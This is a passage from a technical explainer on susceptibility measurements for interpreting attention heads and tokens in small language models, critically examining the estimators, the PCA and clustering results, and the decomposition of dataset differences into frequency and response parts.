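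The heads differed most clearly on the CodeParrot code. At the end of training, head 0:1 had a susceptibility between $-0.05$ and $-0.06$, lower than any other head's, while head 0:0 was between 0.01 and 0.02. Head 0:1 was not an outlier on court opinions or Hacker News. On the web crawl, which makes up about 18% of the full Pile and resembles the rest of it, all the values were small and the heads hardly differed. This follows from the definition, because shifting towards data identical to the training data changes nothing.

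Head 0:1 attends to the previous token. On the same code, the refined LLC had picked out a different head, the induction head 1:6. The two results don't contradict each other, but the measurements are not interchangeable tests for a "code head". Part of the gap between 0:0 and 0:1 comes from the space character, which code uses heavily.

To look for patterns across all the datasets and checkpoints, Baker and colleagues used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few combinations of heads that account for most of the variation. They rescaled each head's values to have the same mean and spread, then found three main patterns:

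| Pattern | Share of variance | Heads involved |
|---|---|---|
| First | 85.8% | All heads together |
| Second | 10.8% | 0:1 on one side, the layer 1 multigram heads (1:0 to 1:5) on the other |
| Third | 1.6% | 0:0 and 0:5 on one side; 0:2, 0:7 and both induction heads on the other |

The second pattern is more interesting because it recovers the layer 1 multigram heads as a group, which earlier ablations had identified without using susceptibilities. The first pattern may be partly an effect of the estimator, because the contribution from the full draws has nearly the same dataset factor for every head, and rescaling removes much of the remaining difference between heads. Repeating the PCA with only $-\mathrm{Cov}_C(\phi,\Delta L)$ would show how much of the 85.8% this contribution accounts for.

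### How the response relates to the refined LLC

Baker and colleagues describe a susceptibility as a kind of rate of change of the refined LLC. The two are closely related but can have opposite signs.

The refined LLC on the mixture is $n\beta$ times the average rise in the mixture's own loss, $L^h(w)-L^h(w^*)$. Increasing $h$ therefore changes both the posterior and the quantity being averaged, whereas the component observable always uses the training loss. *Mapping data sensitivities in global QCD analysis* (2026), a paper on fitting particle-physics data, gives the general rule for an observable $F$ that itself depends on the shift. In the notation used here, it is

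$$\frac{d\langle F\rangle}{dh}=\Big\langle\frac{\partial F}{\partial h}\Big\rangle-n\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}(F,\Delta L).$$

In the one-weight example with probe curvature 40, multiplying by $n\beta$ makes the first term $+0.375$ and the second $-0.281$. The LLC estimate therefore rises at a rate of 0.094 as $h$ increases, while the susceptibility, which captures only the second term, is negative. The probe data narrow the posterior, but they also increase the loss caused by each displacement, and this increase has the larger effect on the estimate.

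Without the localization penalty, the terms are $+0.5$ and $-0.5$, which correctly cancel because the true learning coefficient is 0.5 for every mixture. The susceptibility is still negative, so it responds to curvature even where the learning coefficient does not.

Baker and colleagues let the observable change with $h$ when they derive the link. A finite difference between the refined LLCs at $h=0.1$ and $h=0$ then gives the rate directly, but requires running the sampler again on each mixture. This difference shows whether a head's complexity would rise, which can't be determined from the sign of a susceptibility.

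### When the observable is the loss on other data

The slope dropped out of the one-weight example because the training loss is flat at $w^*$. If the observable is instead the loss on some other data, it generally has a slope too, and two slopes do covary. For two losses with slopes $s_1,s_2$ and curvatures $c_1,c_2$, the covariance at the same settings is

$$\frac{s_1s_2}{800}+\frac{c_1c_2}{2\cdot800^2}.$$

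With slopes of 1 and curvatures of 40, each term is 0.00125.

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, use this covariance to estimate how training examples affect a model's predictions. Their Bayesian influence function is

$$\mathrm{BIF}(i,j)=-\mathrm{Cov}(\ell_i,\ell_j),$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss on a training example and $\ell_j$ the loss on a query. A negative value predicts that giving example $i$ more weight would lower the loss on query $j$. The other examples keep their weight, so $\ell_i$ takes the place of the difference $\Delta L$.

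The slope term has long been studied in statistics. Classical influence functions estimate how the best-fitting weights would move if one example counted for more, and how that movement would change the query's loss. The result is $-g_j^\top H^{-1}g_i$, where $g_i$ and $g_j$ are the gradients of the two losses and $H$ is the Hessian of the training loss. When $H$ is degenerate it has no inverse, and the usual remedy is to add a constant to its diagonal. Kreer and colleagues show that the localization penalty has the same effect, and that the leading term of their covariance is this damped influence function. For the component observable, the leading term is zero at a minimum of the training loss, so a susceptibility measures the shared curvature that classical influence functions leave out.

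Unlike component susceptibilities, influence functions can also be tested by retraining the model on different data and checking their predictions. Kreer and colleagues retrained a small image classifier (ResNet-9) on many random subsets of its data and correlated the resulting losses with the predicted ones. Their method did about as well as EK-FAC, a leading approximation to classical influence functions. It did worse than EK-FAC in a similar test on fine-tuning the language model Pythia-14M. They attribute this to the difficulty of sampling in language models. Component susceptibilities rely on the same kind of sampling, so this result is a reason for caution about applying them to language models.

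Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025), in *The Loss Kernel*, compute the same covariance for all pairs of inputs to find which inputs a model handles similarly. They use "probe distribution" to mean the local posterior over weights, not a data source. If two tasks depend on entirely separate weights, their losses should in theory have zero covariance. To test this, they trained a two-layer transformer on addition and division modulo 97, with separate symbols for each task. Covariances between the tasks clustered narrowly around zero, while those within a task were much larger. For an image classifier (Inception-v1), the inputs grouped consistently with an independent hierarchy of categories, with animals separated from objects.

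Two losses can have zero covariance even when they depend on the same weight. In the formula above, for example, slopes of 1 and $-1$ with curvatures of 40 give a covariance of exactly zero. Adam and colleagues treat the kernel as a way to generate hypotheses, because it reveals correlation and not causation.

### Networks trained on physical data

Experimenters can often vary one property of a physical system smoothly, which they can't do with text. In *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026) used two simulated systems in which the relevant rules are known exactly.

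The first was percolation on a 16-by-16 grid. A random process fills each site with probability $h$, and the dataset keeps only grids in which filled sites connect the bottom row to the top. Here $h$ is a property of the data instead of a mixing fraction. A transformer with 15 million weights trained on grids with $h$ between 0.35 and 0.6. It learned to predict the sites one at a time, starting from the bottom row.

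Changing $h$ slightly gives more weight to grids with more filled sites. The derivative of the loss is therefore itself a covariance, taken over grids:

$$\frac{\partial L^h}{\partial h}=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_x\big(K(x),\ell(x,w)\big)}{h(1-h)},$$

where $K(x)$ is the number of filled sites in grid $x$ and $\ell(x,w)$ is the model's loss on it. The susceptibility is minus the covariance, over sampled weights, between this derivative and the observable $L^h$. The sampler followed $L^h$ for each value of $h$ separately, so the gradient check for probe-guided sampling matters here too.

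The overall susceptibility was negative for low $h$ and positive for high $h$, changing sign near $h = 0.475$, the middle of the training range. It shrank towards zero at every $h$ as training went on. Hitchcock and colleagues interpret this as the model becoming calibrated across the range, which would happen with any such mixture and has little to do with percolation.

They then kept only the losses at critical sites. A site is critical if, given the sites the model has already seen, the grid can percolate only if that site is filled. A simple algorithm finds every critical site. The susceptibility restricted to these sites was positive for all $h$ and largest for small $h$, which suggested that sparse grids are best for learning about percolation. A plausible reason is that the connecting path in a sparse grid is thin, so more of its sites are critical.

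The team tested the resulting prediction by retraining the model on data weighted towards low or high $h$, then having it complete the top half of grids drawn evenly from the whole range. Models trained on more sparse grids learned to build connected paths sooner, as predicted. Simpler measures were less clear. The loss did not vary steadily with $h$, and the size of its gradient was noisy. However, the dot product between the gradient at each $h$ and the gradient at critical sites ranked the values of $h$ consistently, although it changed sign twice during training. An investigator with little compute might reasonably try this dot product first.

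The percolation threshold known from physics offered another possible check. On an infinite grid, percolation appears abruptly at $h\approx0.593$, but the susceptibilities showed no unusual change near that value. Hitchcock and colleagues think the grid is probably too small, and the range of $h$ they studied barely extends past the threshold.

The second system was a box of 64 particles that fall and collide, and a transformer predicted their positions and velocities a moment later. The system had no natural parameter, so the team introduced one, $h$, by weighting each state $x$ by $e^{h\psi(x)}$, where $\psi(x)$ is the total collision force. Raising $h$ above zero gives more weight to states with more collisions.

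The component was the set of all attention heads, which are the only parts of this model that pass information between particles. Its susceptibility was positive early in training and then quickly turned negative, just as the prediction error for colliding particles dropped, while the susceptibility of the whole network stayed flat. The error on colliding particles had already shown this change, so the result is more a check on the method than a discovery. The change of sign may not be due entirely to the attention heads, because the sign of a component's susceptibility can depend on the weights outside it, as the constructed case with $N$ weights showed.

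The sampling was more careful than in the language-model work. The percolation runs used 12 chains of 10,240 steps and discarded the first 9,728 steps of each. With $\gamma=0.5$ and $n\beta=50$, the localization penalty mattered only in directions with curvature below about 0.01. Hitchcock and colleagues chose the settings by inspecting the loss along the chains, without looking at the susceptibilities, which makes it harder to tune the settings towards a desired result. They did not test systematically whether other settings would give susceptibilities with the same signs.

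## Tracing a dataset's signal to tokens and recurring patterns

In the 3-million-weight model, head 0:1 responded more negatively than any other head to a shift towards GitHub code. Code differs from the rest of the training data in brackets, variable names, indentation and much else, so one number for the whole dataset can't show which difference caused the response. Baker and colleagues measured the response to individual tokens to look for the source.

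### From a dataset to its tokens

A per-token susceptibility measures the response to giving slightly more weight to one token $y$ after one context $x$. The probe distribution then contains a single case, with loss $\ell_{xy}(w)=-\log p(y\mid x,w)$. For a component $C$,

$$\chi_{xy}=-\mathrm{Cov}\big(\phi_C,\;\ell_{xy}-L\big).$$

The loss on a dataset is the average of the losses on its tokens, and the covariance with an average is the average of the covariances. A dataset's susceptibility is therefore the average of its per-token susceptibilities:

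$$\chi=\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim q'}\big[\chi_{xy}\big].$$

Over the training distribution this average is zero. A dataset's value thus depends on how its tokens and contexts differ from the training mixture.

The check mentioned in the previous section, which found a fitted slope of 9.79 against a predicted 10 and a correlation of 0.958, relies on this identity. Baker and colleagues estimated the per-token values for each dataset from 160 texts with 1,023 predictions each, or about 163,700 tokens. Since the identity is exact, the check tests the estimates and not the theory. Individual values can still be inaccurate. For head 0:1 on code, the per-token average implies a dataset value of −0.040, but the direct measurement was between −0.05 and −0.06.

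The same argument works for any loss that averages over separate items. Wang, Donoway and Murfet applied it to the pairs of answers used to train a reward model, a model that scores chatbot responses and in this case has 9 billion weights. Reweighting the pairs to remove a bias towards long, heavily formatted answers made the model worse on safety-related questions that deserve an answer. They traced most of this side effect to a small class of pairs and confirmed it with an ablation.

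### What the signs mean

Baker and colleagues standardize the values before interpreting them. For each head, they subtract the mean over all sampled tokens and divide by the standard deviation. The reason for subtracting is that

$$\chi_{xy}=-\mathrm{Cov}(\phi_C,\ell_{xy})+\mathrm{Cov}(\phi_C,L),$$

and the last term is the same for every token. Dividing stops the heads with the largest responses from dominating the analysis.

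They take a negative standardized value to mean that the head supports the continuation, because changes to the head that raise the training loss also tend to make this token less likely. They call this expression. A positive value, which they call suppression, means that such changes tend to make the token more likely, as if the head had been lowering its probability.

Subtracting the mean also moves the zero point, so a positive standardized value may mean only that a token depends on the head less than most tokens do. For example, if a head's covariance with the loss is 0.03 for the average token and 0.01 for "court", damage to the head still tends to make "court" harder to predict, but the centred value is +0.02, which looks like opposition.

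The draws in which all the weights move are another complication because, as the previous section showed, they add a contribution that grows with the damage a whole-network perturbation does to the probe. Among single tokens, this contribution should be positive for rare ones that the intact model predicts confidently from context, since perturbing the whole network ruins those predictions. It should be negative for common tokens, to which even a damaged model still gives a fairly high probability.

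The extreme values that Baker and colleagues list fit this account. Many heads have their highest values for continuations such as "://" after "http" or "ength" after "wavel", and their lowest for spaces and words such as "of" and "and". It would be odd if most of the network worked against predicting "://" where it is almost certain.

The size of the values supports the same conclusion. Head 0:0 has a mean of −1.49 for spaces. Even if the head's LLC were 100, its effect on the training loss would have a standard deviation of only about $\sqrt{100}/30\approx0.33$ across the draws. A covariance cannot exceed the product of the two standard deviations, so the loss on a typical space would need a standard deviation of about 4.5 when only this head moves, which seems far too much. Recomputing the values from the component-only draws would show how much each sign depends on the head itself.

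The weights do not confirm the signs either. Baker and colleagues found no consistent relation between each head's average value for a token and how strongly the head's output directly raises that token's score. This comparison ignores the indirect effects that layer 0 heads have through layer 1, so it does not refute the interpretation. The per-token values also correlate only weakly with the effects of ablation, which a later section examines. Differences between heads on the same token are safer to interpret than the sign of either head's value, because subtracting the values cancels part of the whole-network contribution.

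### Spaces and the GitHub outlier

To explain why head 0:1 was so far below head 0:0 on code, Baker and colleagues added up the raw values for all the sampled tokens:

| | Head 0:0 | Head 0:1 |
|---|---|---|
| Total of positive values | 171,561 | 139,458 |
| Total of negative values | −145,342 | −205,255 |
| Sum | 26,219 | −65,797 |
| Mean for the space token | −1.49 | −1.89 |

Baker and colleagues focused on the negative totals, which differ by about 60,000. The space token contributes roughly ten times as much to these totals as any other token. It occurs about 43,000 times, and its means differ by 0.40, which accounts for about 17,000 of the gap. Spaces are more frequent here than in court opinions (32,000) or Hacker News (16,000), where head 0:1 was not an outlier. They conclude that the head's stronger response to spaces is a primary reason for its low value on code.

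The totals support the weaker conclusion that spaces matter because they are numerous. The dataset values depend on the sums, which differ by about 92,000 between the two heads. Spaces make up 26% of the tokens in the code but account for only 19% of that difference, because the average gap between the heads is 0.40 for a space and about 0.62 for any other token.

The frequency of spaces alone explains even less of the gap. If spaces had the same average values in court opinions as in code, the 11,000 extra spaces in code would add only about 4,400 to the gap, or 5% of it. Most of the signal must come from other tokens or from the contexts in which spaces occur. The next section covers a more direct test, which adjusts the dataset values for token frequencies.

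The totals also show how much the positive and negative values in a dataset cancel. For head 0:0 on the general web crawl, the positive values add up to 128,026 and the negative ones to −130,095, leaving −2,069. (Baker and colleagues print −966, which doesn't match their totals.) A dataset susceptibility near zero therefore doesn't mean that a head's susceptibilities for individual tokens are near zero. Even in the GitHub value for head 0:0, 92% of the total magnitude cancels, so a modest change in the sampled texts could alter the value considerably.

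### When the same token gets two kinds of response

An average over all occurrences of a token can mix very different cases. On scientific preprints, the values of head 0:0 for "to" fall into two separate groups, typically positive when "to" is an English word and negative when it belongs to a LaTeX command, such as the arrow in $N\to\infty$. The values for "to" split similarly on GitHub code.

For induction head 1:7, slashes on Hacker News fall into two groups. Their values are typically positive in web addresses and negative in pairs of alternatives such as "saving/committing". In the Enron emails, slashes in web addresses again have positive values, but the other group is larger, has values closer to zero, and includes dates and internal mail addresses. Two datasets with the same number of slashes could therefore produce different responses in this head.

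The per-token values also generally rise with the length of the preceding text, most steeply in the layer 1 multigram heads after about ten tokens. Baker and colleagues suggest that these heads suppress repetition and that a longer text contains more sequences that could be repeated. The same rise could come from the whole-network contribution, since a model with more context makes more confident predictions, which a perturbation can ruin.

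### Principal components of the response matrix

The per-token values form a response matrix, with a row for each token in its context and a column for each head. Applied to this matrix, principal component analysis (PCA) gives every token a score on each component. Baker and colleagues sampled 20,000 tokens from each dataset, standardized the columns and analysed the two layers separately. To interpret a component, they checked which simple patterns were common among the tokens with the most extreme scores:

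| Component | Share of variance, layer 0 | Share of variance, layer 1 | Tokens with extreme scores | Heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 95.34% | 99.14% | Word endings, repeated sequences and closing brackets against word starts and spaces | All in the same direction |
| Second | 1.83% | 0.39% | Word endings against repeated sequences | The induction circuit against all others |
| Third | 0.73% | 0.11% | Closing brackets, among others | Several heads known to close brackets, among others |

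Here, a repeated sequence is a pair of tokens that has already occurred in the text and whose second token follows the first at most 5% of the time in general.

Baker and colleagues interpret the first component as word segmentation, meaning that the model has learned where words begin and end. The tokens fit that interpretation, but they also fit the whole-network explanation, because word endings, repeated sequences and closing brackets are predictable from context and spaces are common everywhere. As in the PCA of whole datasets, the whole network's contribution could produce a component in which all heads agree, and such a component is not evidence that any one head has specialized.

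The second component, the contrast mentioned earlier for heads 1:6 and 1:7, is more useful for that purpose. It separates the five heads of the induction circuit (the induction, previous-token and current-token heads) from the other eleven.

### How much a small share can support

The second component's 0.39% share of the variance is a poor guide to whether it is noise, because the first component accounts for almost all of the variance. Without the first component, the second accounts for 39% of the remaining variance in layer 0 and 45% in layer 1. If the seven remaining components were equally strong, each would account for 14%.

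The match with known heads is better evidence than the existence of a contrast, because the second component has to put some heads on each side when the first weights them all roughly equally. Eight heads can split into two groups in 127 ways, so if every split were equally likely, the chance of recovering the induction circuit in both layers would be about one in 16,000. The grouping also recurs in the other three models, although different heads play these roles there. In one, for example, the induction head is 1:0, which is a multigram head in the original model.

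The standard account of an induction circuit includes a previous-token head and an induction head, but no current-token head. *Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) adds a current-token head to the definition, which partly fits the definition to the result and makes the match slightly less impressive.

Baker and colleagues also repeated the PCA on ten random samples of tokens and found little variation. This shows that the choice of tokens did not produce the components, but it doesn't test the sampler. All the tokens share the same few hundred draws of the weights, so a chance pattern in those draws would affect every sample of tokens alike. Repeating the SGLD runs with new noise would be a more demanding test, especially for the third component. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that this component's interpretation is already less secure, because it also includes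 head 1:4, whose role in matching brackets is unclear.

A small but reproducible component can therefore support the claim that a group of heads responds differently to a pattern. It can't show that the pattern accounts for much of what those heads do, or that it drives their response to a whole dataset. The result also recovered groups from a circuit that was already known. A new group of heads found in a component this small would need confirmation by another method.

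### Modes as reasons for a continuation

Tokens are a crude unit of analysis because different tokens can follow their contexts for the same reason. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* defines such a reason mathematically. It arranges the true probabilities $q(y\mid x)$ in a table with a column for each context and a row for each continuation, then applies singular value decomposition, the calculation behind PCA. This produces modes, each of which pairs a weighting of contexts with a weighting of continuations and has a singular value that measures its strength.

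Gordon and colleagues work through a small example. After a full stop, the next token is either a capitalized word or a newline. Of three equally common contexts, one always leads to a capital, one always leads to a newline, and one leads to each half the time. With the weighting for context frequency, the table is

$$\frac1{\sqrt3}\begin{pmatrix}1&0&\tfrac12\\[2pt]0&1&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}.$$

The stronger mode, with singular value 0.71, gives equal weight to all three contexts and equal weight to both continuations. The weaker mode, with singular value 0.58, contrasts capitals with newlines and gives the undecided context no weight. A continuation has a large coefficient on this contrast only if its context favours one of the two outcomes.

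Writing the per-token susceptibility in terms of modes gives

$$\chi_{xy}=\sum_{\alpha,\beta}s_{\alpha\beta}(xy)\,\chi_{\alpha\beta}-\bar\chi,$$

where $\alpha$ labels a weighting of contexts and $\beta$ a weighting of continuations. The coefficient $s_{\alpha\beta}(xy)$ measures how strongly these weightings apply to $y$ after $x$, and depends only on the data. The response $\chi_{\alpha\beta}$ depends on the model and component but not on the particular token, and the constant $\bar\chi$ makes the average over the training distribution zero. Apart from this constant, the response matrix is a product

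$$X=AR,$$

where $A$ contains the coefficients of each probe on the patterns and $R$ contains the response of each component to each pattern.

A constructed example shows why this matters for specialization. Suppose there are only two patterns, repetition and bracket matching. A shift towards code has coefficients 2 and 1 on them, and a shift towards legal text has coefficients 1 and 2. Head A responds to repetition with −0.03 and to brackets with 0, while head B responds with −0.01 and −0.02. The dataset responses are then:

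| | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|
| Code | −0.06 | −0.04 |
| Legal text | −0.03 | −0.05 |

Neither head A nor head B responds to code or law as such, although A looks like a code head and B like a legal head. The heads' functions are in $R$, not in the dataset labels, which describe the probes.

PCA cannot recover $A$ and $R$ from $X$ alone, because any invertible matrix $M$ gives another factorization, $X=(AM)(M^{-1}R)$. PCA chooses one with orthogonal components, which are generally mixtures of the underlying patterns. Nobody can calculate the true modes of natural language either, because that would require knowing $q(y\mid x)$ for every context.

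Any complete set of patterns would allow a similar decomposition, so the algebra doesn't single out modes. The theory makes a substantial claim only if it also assumes that a few modes explain most continuations and that the model responds strongly to them. For whole datasets, Baker and colleagues derive the product only for shifts that change what follows each context but not how often each context occurs. A shift towards code changes both, so the derivation doesn't cover it. The per-token version from Gordon and colleagues doesn't have this restriction.

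If the assumption holds, two continuations that follow their contexts for similar reasons should have similar responses across the heads. But two continuations can also have similar responses because the model has never learned the pattern that distinguishes them. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* shows, under assumptions about the model's gradients, that LLC estimates are insensitive to modes below a threshold that depends partly on the inverse temperature. Susceptibilities rely on the same kind of sampling, so a rare pattern may have no visible effect on them even if the model has learned it.

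### 510 clusters in Pythia-14M

Gordon and colleagues tested the prediction that similar continuations have similar responses in a study they released in January 2026 and presented that year at ICML, a machine-learning conference. The 13 Pile subsets supplied 780,000 tokens in context. For each one, they computed the susceptibilities of 32 components of Pythia-14M, then looked for groups of tokens with similar responses:

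1. They standardized each column and subtracted the mean of each row. This removes the response that all components share, including much of any whole-network contribution.
2. They linked each token to its 45 nearest neighbours, with stronger links between closer tokens.
3. From a random token, they explored its surroundings for a group with low conductance, which is the share of the group's links that lead outside it.
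4. They set that group aside and started again from another token. They discarded groups of fewer than 20 tokens and searches that ended in the dense main body of the data.

The 510 resulting clusters average 976 tokens each and together cover about 500,000 of the tokens. Claude Opus 4.5 proposed a label for each cluster, and people reviewed the labels. In most of the 30 clusters sampled at random, a single theme described more than 90% of the examples.

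Some clusters separate different uses of one token. An asterisk has separate clusters for multiplication and for emphasis in formatted text, and an opening bracket has separate clusters for function calls and lists of options. Other clusters group different tokens with the same use, such as "will", "must" and "should" after a subject, or single-letter variables after a multiplication sign. Related clusters can also form a sequence, such as those for an HTML tag's opening angle bracket, tag name, attributes and closing tag.

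These examples are good evidence that the responses depend on context as well as token identity. They are weaker evidence that each cluster has a distinct mechanism, because one or two preceding tokens would be enough to make many of the distinctions. The study also sorts tokens rather than heads, so to claim specialization, an investigator would need to find which components set a cluster apart and test them.

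#### Comparison with random noise

To check whether the training loss affects the result, Gordon and colleagues removed it from the sampler by setting $n\beta=0$, which leaves the sampler adding Gaussian noise of equal size in every direction. With this noise, the method found 288 clusters averaging 567 tokens each. The first principal component's share of the variance rose from 71% to 87%, so the model's components behaved more alike. Opening and closing quotation marks no longer formed separate clusters.

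The comparison shows that the choice of perturbations affects what the method can distinguish. At the settings for Pythia-14M, with $n\beta=3$ and $\gamma=300$, the localization penalty outweighs the data in every direction with curvature below 100. The steeper directions must therefore account for most of the difference. The Gaussian draws move further from the trained weights in those directions, so they probably damage the model more. Repeating the comparison with noise scaled to cause the same average rise in training loss would separate the effect of the perturbations' direction from the effect of their size.

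#### Matches with sparse autoencoder features

Gordon and colleagues also compared the clusters with the features of sparse autoencoders, small networks that represent a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. No autoencoders were available for Pythia-14M, so they used existing ones for three layers of Pythia-70M, with 32,768 features per layer.

For each cluster, they took up to 30 examples and looked for a feature that was unusually active on the cluster's tokens. A feature counted as a match if, in at least 80% of the examples, its activation was above 0.1 and in the top tenth of its activations within a 60-token window. They found a match for 259 of the 510 clusters. Nearly all the matching features were active on fewer than 5% of tokens from other clusters.

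The low rate on other clusters shows that the matching features are specific, but not how often an arbitrary but tidy group of tokens would have a match. Among nearly 100,000 features, one might well match a group containing every "will" in the sample. Running the same search on groups defined only by token identity would give a fairer baseline. Gordon and colleagues also warn against reading too much into the match rate, because several autoencoder features can apply to one token, while their method assigns each token to a single cluster.

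#### Larger models

The clusters also persisted in models with up to 1.4 billion weights. Gordon and colleagues recomputed the susceptibilities of the same tokens in five larger Pythia models and measured the conductance of the original clusters. It was well below 1 in every model, compared with about 1 for random groups of tokens.

However, random groups are a weak baseline, because all the Pythia models were trained on the Pile with the same tokenizer, and the tokens in a cluster are often identical or share their immediate context. The result supports the claim that the clusters reflect patterns in the data that larger models also respond to, but it doesn't show that larger models handle these patterns with similar components.

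A new search in the larger models found fewer clusters, between 241 and 358. Larger models presumably recognize more patterns, so the drop probably reflects the method, and the number of clusters does not measure how many patterns a model has learned. Gordon and colleagues suggest that sampling becomes harder with more weights, that distances become noisier with more components, and that responses to more patterns may blur the clusters.

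### How pattern responses grow during training

Wang, Baker and colleagues tracked the per-token responses throughout the training of the 3-million-weight model. They summarized these responses by averaging over all tokens that fit a pattern, such as word endings or repeated sequences. This average is a practical substitute for the response to a mode, and it works well if the chosen pattern corresponds to a mode.

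Up to step 900, the responses differed little between patterns, and the first principal component of all sixteen heads accounted for 98.8% of the variance. The averages then began to separate. Those for repeated sequences were small and negative until about step 2,000, then rose slowly until shortly before step 10,000 and rapidly after that.

The second component developed at the same time, with its share of the variance among tokens in repeated sequences rising from 2.3% at step 9,000 to 6.4% at step 17,500. This agrees with earlier measurements of the model, which showed the connections between previous-token and induction heads strengthening gradually from about step 2,000 and most of the improvement in induction coming after step 8,500. The second component is more convincing evidence that the circuit was forming than the averages, which could rise in every head simply because the model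 had become good at predicting repetition and perturbing it could therefore raise its loss more.

Wang, Baker and colleagues also found a previously undescribed structure when they plotted the tokens with UMAP, which places tokens with similar responses close together. Some of the space tokens formed a separate fin, ordered roughly by how many spaces preceded them. This suggests that the model learns to distinguish, and perhaps count, positions in a run of spaces, although the researchers could not explain how.

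UMAP can create misleading shapes, so they varied its neighbourhood size from 15 to the equivalent of about 8,000 and ignored any shape that did not appear at every setting. The fin does not show up in a plot of the first three principal components, which together account for 98.4% of the variance. It depends on later components, the largest of which accounts for 0.33%, so small components can contain structure that the main ones miss. However, the tokenizer probably makes the fin more prominent, because it often turns an indented line into many separate space tokens. The Pythia tokenizer has single tokens for runs of up to 24 spaces, so Pythia would have far fewer spaces to count in the same code.

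Three other training runs also produced the fin and a similar overall arrangement, but the fin developed differently in two of them. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) points out that the susceptibility framework does not test whether a response is reproducible, because it estimates averages around fixed weights and has no independent continuations of training to compare. A change between two checkpoints is informative only if it is larger than the variation between such continuations. The four runs provide a partial check on the broad pattern, but not on the timing of a small change in one of them.

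*Patterning* (2026) uses the per-pattern responses to choose which tokens to reweight during training, aiming to change how the induction circuit forms. If reweighting a pattern changes the circuit in the predicted direction, this is much stronger evidence of a connection than two curves rising at the same time.

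## Choosing probe sets that do not decide the answer

When Baker and colleagues used court opinions as a probe, some of the most negative responses of heads 1:4 and 1:5 involved full stops in abbreviations such as "Sup. Ct." and hyphens that split a word at the end of a line. These hyphens have nothing to do with law, but someone who compared the heads' average responses to court opinions and to news might conclude that the heads specialize in legal text, when much of the difference came from abbreviations and page layout.

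### A procedure

The steps below use the claim that head 1:5 specializes in legal text as an example.

1. State the claim in a form that a measurement could contradict. It should name the component, the comparison and the direction, as in "head 1:5 responds more negatively to court opinions than the other layer 1 heads do".
2. Name the property of the data that should drive the response. For legal text this could be the vocabulary, the citation format or the page layout, and each predicts something different.
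3. Choose probe sets that differ in that property and in little else. The cleanest pairs come from editing the same documents. To test the effect of layout, for example, rejoin the words that line breaks have split and change nothing else.
4. Add controls for which the right answer is known, or from which the property is missing.
5. Fix the analysis before estimating anything. This covers the sampler settings, the number of texts, the rules for excluding a text, the statistic and the smallest difference that would count. Any tuning should use pilot texts that the final measurement leaves out.
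6. Report every probe set tried, including those discarded and the reason.

Wang and colleagues did something close to step 2 for code when they inferred a direction for each type of head from how common repeated syntax and multigrams are in code. Baker and colleagues chose their 13 Pile subsets by a rule unrelated to the results. They started from a version of the Pile without its copyrighted parts and dropped subsets with too few rows. Even a neutral rule limits what a study can find. The copyrighted parts included collections of books and film subtitles, so a head that specialized in dialogue could easily have gone unnoticed.

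### Splitting a difference into frequency and response

Two probe sets can produce different averages even if the component responds to every pattern in exactly the same way. Suppose that a head's per-token susceptibility is −2 on induction tokens (those that complete a repeated sequence) and 0 on all others. If 10% of the tokens in set A and 30% of those in set B are induction tokens, the averages are

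$$0.1\times(-2)+0.9\times0=-0.2\qquad\text{and}\qquad0.3\times(-2)+0.7\times0=-0.6.$$

The response to B is three times as large, but the head processes an induction token the same way in B as in A.

To separate the two possible causes, sort the tokens into patterns so that each token belongs to exactly one. Let $f_k$ be the share of tokens with pattern $k$ and $r_k$ their average response. The difference between the sets is then

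$$\chi_B-\chi_A=\underbrace{\sum_k\big(f_k^B-f_k^A\big)\,r_k^A}_{\text{frequency part}}+\underbrace{\sum_k f_k^B\,\big(r_k^B-r_k^A\big)}_{\text{response part}}.$$

In the example, the frequency part is $0.2\times(-2)+(-0.2)\times0=-0.4$ and the response part is zero. Frequency therefore accounts for the whole difference.

Economists and demographers use this formula, the Kitagawa–Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, to study gaps between groups of people. *Common Functional Decompositions Can Mis-attribute Differences in Outcomes Between Populations* (2025) gives a general version, with one term for differences in people's characteristics and another for differences in outcome among people with the same characteristics. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) computes a version over cells defined by occupation, industry and seniority. Here, the cells are token patterns.

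The split is less clear-cut when the responses differ as well. Suppose that the response in B is −0.5 on induction tokens and −1 on the rest, so that B averages −0.85 and the difference from A is −0.65. The formula above values the change in frequency at A's responses, but B's responses would do just as well:

| Responses used for the frequency part | Frequency part | Response part |
|---|---|---|
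| Those of A | −0.40 | −0.25 |
| Those of B | +0.10 | −0.75 |
| Average of the two | −0.15 | −0.50 |

Frequency accounts for most of the difference if we use A's responses, but its contribution has the opposite sign if we use B's. *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (2026) warns about this kind of reversal and notes that averaging the two versions hides information when their signs differ. *Model-Agnostic Decomposition of the Difference in Mean Response Between Two Groups* (2026) makes the weight between the groups an explicit choice. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) gives a three-part version with a separate interaction term. In this example, the parts are −0.40 for frequency, −0.75 for response and +0.50 for their interaction. An interaction that large is a reason not to describe the difference as mainly due to frequency or mainly due to response. Reporting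 both of the first two rows is the simplest safeguard.

#### What counts as the same pattern

The response part also depends on how finely the investigator sorts the tokens. As noted earlier, head 0:0 responds positively to "to" as an English word and negatively to "to" in a LaTeX command. Suppose these responses are +1 and −1, and that "to" is an English word in 90% of its occurrences in one dataset and 50% in another. The average responses are then 0.8 and 0. If the investigator treats "to" as one pattern, the whole difference falls into the response part, but if the investigator treats the two uses as separate patterns, it falls into the frequency part.

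For any fixed model, component and set of draws, a per-token susceptibility depends only on the token and its context. If every context had its own category, the response part would always be zero. A non-zero response part therefore means that the datasets differ in some way that the categories don't capture, which could be the property of interest or something trivial such as position in the text.

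The patterns that Baker and colleagues defined need adjusting before they fit the formula, because a token can belong to several of them and their shares add up to more than 100% in some datasets. Their definition of an induction token is also a problem, because its 5% limit on how often the second token follows the first uses probabilities from the whole Pile. A pair that is common in code but rare elsewhere, perhaps "self" after an opening bracket, could pass this test. The pair's second occurrence in a file would then count as induction, although a head that had memorized the pair could predict the second token without looking back. Estimating the probability within each probe set would avoid this.

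#### Applying the adjustment to spaces

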